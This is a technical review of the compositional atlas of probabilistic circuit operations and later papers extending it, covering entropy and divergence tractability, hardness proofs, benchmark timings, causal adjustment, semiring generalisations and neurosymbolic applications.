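The atlas also shows that computing the entropy without determinism is coNP-hard, or at least as hard as establishing that a logical formula has no solution. The proof reuses the circuit *agree* + *check* from the previous section, whose value is always 0, 1 or 2. Since v·log v is 0 when v is 0 or 1, only grids that both circuits accept contribute to the entropy, so it is 0 exactly when the formula has no solution. Each solution contributes −2·log 2, so dividing the entropy by this amount gives the number of solutions. Computing the entropy is therefore also #P-hard, which is a stronger result than the atlas states.

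Rényi entropies and Rényi divergences are two families of measures with a parameter α, called the order. As α approaches 1, the Rényi entropy approaches the Shannon entropy and the Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The logarithm is applied to the value of the integral, which is a single number, so the only operations needed on the circuits before integration are powers and products. When α is a whole number of at least 2, the Rényi divergence needs only q to be deterministic, because repeated multiplication gives p^α if p is structured-decomposable. Computing the divergence then takes O(|p|^α·|q|) time. There was no exact algorithm for the Rényi divergence of circuits before the atlas.

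Vergari and colleagues print the Rényi divergence with the factor 1/(1−α) instead of 1/(α−1), which reverses its sign. On the running example with α = 2, the integral of p²/q is 1.36, so the standard divergence is log 1.36 ≈ 0.307, but the printed formula gives −0.307. The factor 1/(1−α) is correct for the Rényi entropy. The error does not affect which circuits are tractable, but anyone who copies the formula or the code printed with it needs to change the sign.

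One hardness result also has a gap. The atlas states that without determinism, computing the Rényi entropy is #P-hard for positive real orders, even if the circuit is structured-decomposable. But the proof uses the reciprocal, which corresponds to α = −1. The statement also can't hold for every positive order, since the atlas gives a polynomial-time algorithm for order 2 on structured-decomposable circuits. The proof doesn't show whether the problem is hard for orders such as 0.5 or 1.5.

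The mutual information of two groups of variables measures how much knowing one group reduces uncertainty about the other. It compares the joint distribution p(x,y) with the product of p(x) and p(y), so its pipeline includes summing out each group. Taking the logarithms of p(x) and p(y) requires determinism, so Vergari and colleagues require a structured-decomposable and deterministic circuit that remains deterministic after summing out either group. The computation then takes linear time. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* later extended the analysis to pipelines that sum out variables at any point.

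The running example fails this condition, but the mutual information of X1 and X2 is still easy to find, about 0.032 nats, because the sum left after summing out X1 simplifies to B(0.4). In general, however, the problem is coNP-hard. The proof adds a variable Y to the earlier construction:

*agree*·[Y=1] + *check*·[Y=0]

This circuit is deterministic, so its entropy is easy to compute, and so is the entropy of Y. Summing out Y leaves *agree* + *check*, whose entropy is hard to compute. Mutual information is the sum of the two groups' entropies minus their joint entropy, so it is hard to compute too, because knowing it would give the entropy of *agree* + *check*.

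### Expectations

The average of a function f under a distribution p is ∫ p·f, a pipeline with one product and one integral. It is tractable whenever f is a circuit compatible with p, and neither circuit has to be deterministic. Moments such as means and variances are the simplest case. For example, X1·X2 is a single fully factorised product, so its average takes linear time to compute as long as p is smooth and decomposable. In the running example, this average is 0.3, the probability that both variables are 1.

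If f equals 1 where a logical formula is true and 0 elsewhere, the average of f under p is the probability that the formula is true. The formula "X1 or X2" becomes the circuit [X1=1] + [X1=0]·[X2=1], whose average is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. An earlier algorithm used deterministic circuits to handle formulas over binary variables. Vergari and colleagues do not require determinism, and they allow continuous variables, with conditions such as "X3 is at most 5".

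If f is a prediction model, averaging its predictions can handle missing inputs. Suppose a decision tree predicts 5 if X1 is 1, and otherwise predicts 1 if X2 is 1 and 3 if X2 is 0. Suppose also that X2 is known to be 1 and X1 is unknown. Multiplying the tree by p, setting X2 to 1 and summing over X1 gives 0.3·5 + 0.1·1 = 1.6, and dividing by p(X2=1) = 0.4 gives an average prediction of 4. Filling in the most likely value of X1, which is 1, would give a prediction of 5 and ignore the possibility that X1 is 0.

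For an ensemble of k trees of bounded depth, the computation takes O(k·|p|) time, again for any smooth and decomposable p. For regression circuits, which are deeper prediction models, p must be compatible with the model. An earlier algorithm for this case, by Khosravi and colleagues, processes pairs of matching units in the two circuits. They noted that existing algorithms for multiplying distributions, finding the probability of a formula and computing the Kullback-Leibler divergence process similar pairs. In the atlas, all of these computations are pipelines that contain a product.

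### Experiments

Vergari and colleagues implemented the operations in Julia and tested the pipelines on circuits learned from 20 public datasets. They learned the circuits with *Strudel* (Dang, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020), an algorithm that produces deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits. They ran it on each dataset once for 200 iterations and once for 500, to get two circuits to compare. UCLA-StarAI's *circuit-ops-atlas* repository contains the code for learning the circuits and repeating the measurements.

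The products were far smaller than the worst case. On DNA, the dataset with the largest circuits, p has 73,828 edges and q has 856,955, so the bound for their product is about 6.3×10^10. The actual product has 857,029 edges, 74 more than q. On every dataset, the product is at most 2% larger than the larger of the two circuits. But both circuits come from the same learning algorithm and the same data, so their supports probably divide up in similar ways. Two deterministic circuits from different sources could have a much larger product. The logarithms are three to four times as large as the original circuits, consistent with the linear bound.

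The team compared two of the pipelines with dedicated code:

| Query | Dataset | Pipeline | Dedicated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | DNA | 64.7 s | 220.4 s |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Plants | 3.98 s | 3.91 s |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | BBC | 0.308 s | 0.037 s |
| Shannon entropy | DNA | 4.365 s | 0.027 s |
| Shannon entropy | BBC | 0.205 s | 0.005 s |

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the pipeline is faster than the dedicated code only on the DNA dataset. On the other 19, the dedicated code is faster by a factor of up to about eight. For the entropy, the dedicated code is faster on every dataset, by factors of roughly 30 to 250. It computes only one number per unit, whereas the pipeline first builds circuits for log p and p·log p.

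Vergari and colleagues aimed to let people quickly derive algorithms for queries that had none. They state that they were not trying to produce the fastest algorithms. Of the six queries they timed, four had no exact implementation available: the cross-entropy, the Rényi entropy, the Rényi divergence and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. With the operations in place, each of these four takes only a few lines of code. They ran in 0.3 to 53 seconds on the DNA dataset and in less than four seconds on every other dataset.

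## How have later papers extended, corrected and used the atlas?

Most pipelines in the atlas sum out variables only in the last step, and no pipeline takes a maximum. This leaves out queries such as marginal MAP, which finds the most probable values of some variables after summing out the rest. For p, summing out X2 leaves 0.6·[X1=1] + 0.4·[X1=0], whose maximum is 0.6. Summing out X1 instead leaves 0.6·B(0.5) + 0.4·B(0.25). The standard maximisation algorithm takes the largest weighted term at each sum unit, so it compares the maximum of each term, 0.6·0.5 and 0.4·0.75, and returns 0.3. The correct maximum is 0.6, because both terms equal 0.3 when X2 is 0 and the circuit adds them.

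### Tracking which variables make a circuit deterministic

The two cases differ because the branches of p disagree about X1, so they stay apart only as long as X1 remains. In *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, Benjie Wang and Marta Kwiatkowska keep track of this. Call a circuit deterministic in a set of variables S if, at every sum unit that depends on S, the values of S alone leave at most one input that can be non-zero. The circuit p is deterministic in {X1} but not in {X2}. Choi and colleagues had introduced this property, marginal determinism, in 2020. Wang and Kwiatkowska added rules for how it passes through a pipeline:

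- Summing out variables preserves determinism in S if none of those variables is in S.
- Powers preserve it.
- The product of two compatible circuits is deterministic in S if both circuits are and they share all the variables in S.

One applies the rules backwards from each step that needs determinism. For example, the maximisation in marginal MAP over X1 needs a deterministic circuit over X1, so the original circuit has to be deterministic in {X1}. Writing the requirements as labels on a vtree makes it possible to check a pipeline in time polynomial in the number of variables, without building any circuits.

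The same analysis shows how restrictive the atlas's condition for mutual information is. The condition requires the circuit to be deterministic in each of the two groups of variables. Suppose a sum unit depends on both groups and has two inputs, and either group alone is enough to tell the inputs apart. If one group takes values from the first input's support and the other takes values from the second's, the combined assignment has probability zero. A circuit that gives every assignment a positive probability can therefore meet the condition only if the groups are independent, which means their mutual information is zero.

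Wang and Kwiatkowska's main application was causal inference. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients, who make up half of all patients but 80% of those treated. With the drug, 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases recover. The recovery rate among treated patients is 0.8·0.5 + 0.2·0.9 = 0.58, but if everyone took the drug it would be 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·0.9 = 0.7. This correction is called backdoor adjustment. For a treatment X, an outcome Y and background variables Z, the formula is

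p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(z)·p(x,y,z)/p(x,z)

where the sum runs over z, and do(x) means that someone sets X to x. The division needs a deterministic circuit for p(x,z), which comes from summing out Y. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that the adjustment is #P-hard even for structured-decomposable, deterministic circuits. If the circuit is also deterministic in X and Z together, it takes quadratic time. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem on circuits.

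To test it, they drew 1,000 data points from each of five known networks, learned a circuit with the required structure, and compared its estimates with ones from counting frequencies in the data:

| Network | Variables in Z | Error with circuit | Error with counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.022 |
| Child | 13 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
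| Andes | 202 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

The circuits did better on the three networks with many background variables, where few data points have the same values for all of Z, and much worse on the other two. The algorithm is exact for the circuit it receives, but it can't correct a circuit that fits the data badly.

### Sums and maxima in one framework

*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, by Wang, Denis Mauá, Van den Broeck and YooJung Choi, treats summing and maximising as the same operation in different semirings. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that are both associative and commutative, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding its 0 or multiplying by its 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. A semiring doesn't need to have subtraction or division.

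| Semiring | Values | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product | non-negative numbers | a + b | a·b |
| Max-product | non-negative numbers | max(a, b) | a·b |
| Boolean | true and false | OR | AND |

The maximum can serve as addition because a·max(b, c) = max(a·b, a·c) for non-negative numbers. Moving a summation past sum and product units uses only the semiring rules, so the one-pass algorithm for smooth and decomposable circuits works in every semiring.

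The framework has three operators. Aggregation adds up a function over all values of some variables, which means summing in the sum-product semiring and maximising in the max-product semiring. The product multiplies two functions. An elementwise mapping applies a function to every value of a circuit and can move the circuit from one semiring to another as long as it sends 0 to 0.

Marginal MAP then has three steps: aggregate some variables in the sum-product semiring, map the result to the max-product semiring, and aggregate the rest. The mapping keeps every number the same, but it is the step that needs determinism because it replaces each + in the circuit with a max. This replacement is why the calculation for p returned 0.3 instead of 0.6.

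Mapping a logical circuit to numbers can fail in a similar way. The formula "A or A" becomes [A=1] + [A=1], which is 2 when A is true, so counting solutions needs determinism. Finding the heaviest solution under a fully factorised weight function does not, since max(1, 1) is still 1. In probabilistic circuits, by contrast, the total is easy to compute without determinism but the maximum is not.

The choice of semiring also changes which functions are easy to apply. In ordinary arithmetic, the atlas's completeness lemma shows that the identity is the only useful function that preserves both sums and products. In the max-product semiring, positive powers also preserve both, since max(a, b)² = max(a², b²), so applying them doesn't require determinism. The logarithm turns products into sums, so it doesn't fit the general mapping rule, and computing entropies still relies on the atlas's separate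 algorithm for logarithms.

The framework revealed an error in earlier work on two-stage queries such as marginal MAP. Kiesel, Totis and Kimmig stated in 2022 that these queries are tractable on smooth, decomposable and deterministic logical circuits that also satisfy an ordering condition called X-firstness. A counterexample is "(X and Y) or (X and not Y)". For each value of X, the query counts the values of Y that make the formula true, then takes the larger count. The correct answer is 2, because both values of Y work when X is true, but the 2022 algorithm returns 1. The two branches differ only in Y, so they are no longer disjoint once Y is summed out. Wang, Mauá and colleagues prove that such queries can be #P-hard under the 2022 conditions, and that also requiring determinism in X makes them all solvable in linear time.

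### Faster products and lower costs for causal queries

The atlas already had a linear-time method for multiplying a deterministic circuit by itself. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* extends this method to pairs of support-compatible circuits. Their graphs must match unit for unit over the variables they share, and each input of a sum unit may overlap in support only with its counterpart in the other circuit. Multiplying two matching sum units with k inputs each therefore gives at most k non-zero terms out of k². Computing the product takes time proportional to the size of the larger circuit, and neither circuit has to be structured-decomposable.

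Circuits derived from the same deterministic circuit often have this property. For example, summing X2 out of p gives 0.6·[X1=1] + 0.4·[X1=0], whose two branches still match those of p. Dividing p by it one branch at a time gives the conditional distribution of X2 given X1:

[X1=1]·B(0.5) + [X1=0]·B(0.25)

This makes causal adjustment faster. The backdoor formula contains two products. Multiplying p(x,y,z) by the reciprocal of p(x,z) takes linear time, for the reason just given. Multiplying the result by p(z) takes quadratic time in general, but only linear time if the circuit is also deterministic in Z alone, in which case it doesn't have to be structured-decomposable either. The two determinism conditions don't conflict as those for mutual information do, because Z is part of X and Z together.

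Front-door adjustment applies when the common causes of X and Y are unobserved, but X affects Y only through an observed variable Z. Its computational complexity falls from cubic to quadratic with no extra conditions.

A circuit can be compatible with two others but not with their product, as the earlier example with variables A, B, C and D showed. The 2024 paper therefore compares splits over a fixed set of variables that all three circuits contain, and proves that products preserve this restricted kind of compatibility. In the example, no variable occurs in all three circuits, so this result gives no guarantee. The atlas's results for entropies and divergences still hold, because the circuits involved all have the same variables.

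### Multiplying circuits with different splits

Multiplying incompatible circuits is #P-hard in general, but Zhang and colleagues can multiply some of them in polynomial time by rebuilding one circuit to follow the other's vtree. They turn the circuit into a tree of hidden variables whose values indicate which product unit is active for a given scope. For each part of the new circuit, they look for a small set of hidden variables that separates that part from the rest, and create one sum unit for each combination of those variables' values.

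The number of combinations can be exponential, but it stays small for hidden Markov models. A run of observations, such as X3 to X5, depends on the rest of the sequence only through the hidden states at its two ends. With n observations and h hidden states, the original circuit's size is about n·h², and the rebuilt circuit's is about n·h³.

This works whenever the other circuit is contiguous, meaning that the scope of every unit is an unbroken run of variables in the same order. The product of a hidden Markov model p and a contiguous circuit q has at most about |p|²·|q| edges. The circuit q doesn't have to be structured-decomposable. For example, q can be f(X1)·g(X2,X3) + h(X1,X2)·k(X3). If p is contiguous but follows a more balanced vtree, the bound grows somewhat faster than a polynomial.

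None of this contradicts the hardness proof that uses a grid of copied variables, because no ordering of the cells keeps both the rows and the columns contiguous.

### Functions that are easy to sum but have no small circuit

The atlas calls smoothness and decomposability "sufficient and necessary" for tractable integration. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) repeats the phrase but adds "in a single pass". This qualification matters because Choi and colleagues proved necessity only for the one-pass algorithm on a given graph. Their result leaves open whether every function that is easy to sum has a small circuit with these properties.

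The answer is no, under a standard assumption. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, start from the fact that every function of binary variables equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1. For p it is

0.3 − 0.2·x₂ + 0.2·x₁·x₂

Setting a variable to ½ and doubling the polynomial's value sums that variable out. For example, the polynomial equals 0.2 at x₁ = ½ and x₂ = 1, so p(X₂=1) = 0.4. All known models with efficient summation, including smooth and decomposable circuits and determinantal point processes, can be written as small circuits for such polynomials.

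These circuits can also sum over only the assignments with a given number of ones, which is harder. For p, multiplying each value by t for every variable that equals 1 and adding the results gives 0.3 + 0.4t + 0.3t². The coefficient of t, 0.4, is the probability that exactly one variable is 1. So a function cannot have a small circuit of this kind if these restricted sums are hard to compute, even if the full sum is easy.

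Broadrick and colleagues build a function from parity equations, which require an odd number of the listed variables to be 1. The function equals 1 if all the equations hold and 0 otherwise. Summing it is easy because Gaussian elimination finds the independent equations, and each of them halves the number of solutions. Fixing some variables leaves another system of the same kind. But counting the solutions with exactly k ones is #P-hard, even when each equation has only three variables.

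To put every such system into a single function, they include an equation for each triple xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ and add a switch variable y to it. Setting y to 0 enforces the original equation, while a free y takes whichever value makes the new equation true. Another variable, z, always takes the opposite value to y, so each pair adds exactly one to the number of 1s, whatever the value of y.

The result assumes that FP ≠ #P, meaning that #P-hard counting problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. It rules out small circuits that a polynomial-time algorithm can construct, whether or not they are smooth and decomposable. It doesn't affect the theorem that smoothness and decomposability are sufficient.

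There is also a partial result in the other direction. In a model of computation with exact real arithmetic, if an algorithm can efficiently evaluate the polynomial at every point, not just where each variable is 0, ½ or 1, then the function must have small circuits. It is not known whether this holds for ordinary computers.

### Approximating a distribution with a circuit

Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that when a distribution has no small circuit, accepting a small error doesn't avoid the problem in general. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any error below ¼, finding an approximation that allows efficient summation is NP-hard.

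The proof takes a logical formula and adds a variable Y. The new formula is true if Y is true and the original formula holds, or if Y is false and all the other variables are true. Under the uniform distribution over the new formula's solutions, Y is true with probability at least ½ if the original formula has a solution, and is never true otherwise. Summing out everything except Y in an approximation with an error below ¼ would therefore reveal whether the original formula has a solution. The result also covers approximations with a sufficiently small Kullback-Leibler divergence, because a small divergence implies a small total variation distance.

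Leland and Choi also show that requiring determinism can make a circuit much larger, even if the circuit only has to approximate a distribution. They construct distributions over n² variables that have decomposable circuits of polynomial size, and prove without unproven assumptions that any decomposable and deterministic circuit within a distance of about 1/16 of these distributions has size exponential in n. So we can't always take the logarithm of a non-deterministic circuit by first approximating it with a deterministic one of polynomial size. Even an approximation within a small distance can get the probability of a rare event wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

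### Applications

Of the atlas's operations, other papers use the product of compatible circuits most directly. Ahmed and colleagues use it to train neural networks whose outputs should obey logical rules, such as the rules of Sudoku. The network gives a probability for each output variable, and training raises the probability that all the rules hold. Computing that probability exactly is often infeasible, so a common shortcut is to multiply the probabilities of the individual rules as if the rules were independent.

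The shortcut can be inaccurate. For example, if A and B are independently true with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the rules "A or B" and "not A, or B" hold with probabilities 0.76 and 0.64. Multiplying these gives about 0.49, but the probability that both rules hold is 0.4, because they both hold exactly when B is true.

Semantic Strengthening finds the pairs of rules with the highest mutual information and merges each pair into one circuit. To compare two rules, it multiplies their circuits to get the probability that both hold, then uses subtraction to get the probabilities that only one holds or that neither does. In the example, the mutual information is about 0.128 nats. This method is simpler than the atlas's pipeline for mutual information because it compares two yes-or-no events instead of two groups of variables, and it avoids that pipeline's strict determinism condition. Semantic Strengthening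 takes its definition of compatibility from the atlas and its circuits from PySDD, an existing library for a class of deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits.

The plain network solved 16.8% of test Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells. Training with independent rules raised this to 22.1%, and merging rules raised it to 28.0%. For finding shortest paths on game maps, the corresponding figures were 44.8%, 50.4% and 61.2%.

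Repeatedly multiplying circuits eventually makes the result too large. A full 9×9 Sudoku has 810 pairwise constraints, and existing compilers can't combine them all into a circuit in reasonable time. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) cites the atlas for the compatibility condition and for the exponential growth of products with many factors. It represents each constraint as a tensor train, a chain of small matrices with one matrix for each value of each variable. Tensor trains are structured-decomposable circuits, and their exact multiplication is a special case of the product of compatible circuits. The matrix dimensions multiply with each product, so ten constraints with 3×3 matrices can produce matrices with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows. The paper's methods compress the chain after a product. Across six tasks, they estimated the probability that the constraints hold orders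 of magnitude more accurately than earlier approximations.

Some methods for controlling language models also depend on a product, multiplying a hidden Markov model over text by an automaton that accepts only texts satisfying a constraint. Both process text from left to right, so they split the variables in the same way. Zhang and colleagues, who rebuild a circuit before running the product algorithm, show that the constraint could instead be a context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. For a grammar with m rules and texts of length n, the circuit has size about m·n³ and is contiguous but not structured-decomposable.

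Other papers cite the atlas without running any of its algorithms. Broadrick and colleagues, for instance, cite it for an existing way to sum over assignments with a fixed number of ones in structured circuits, but their own method works on polynomials.
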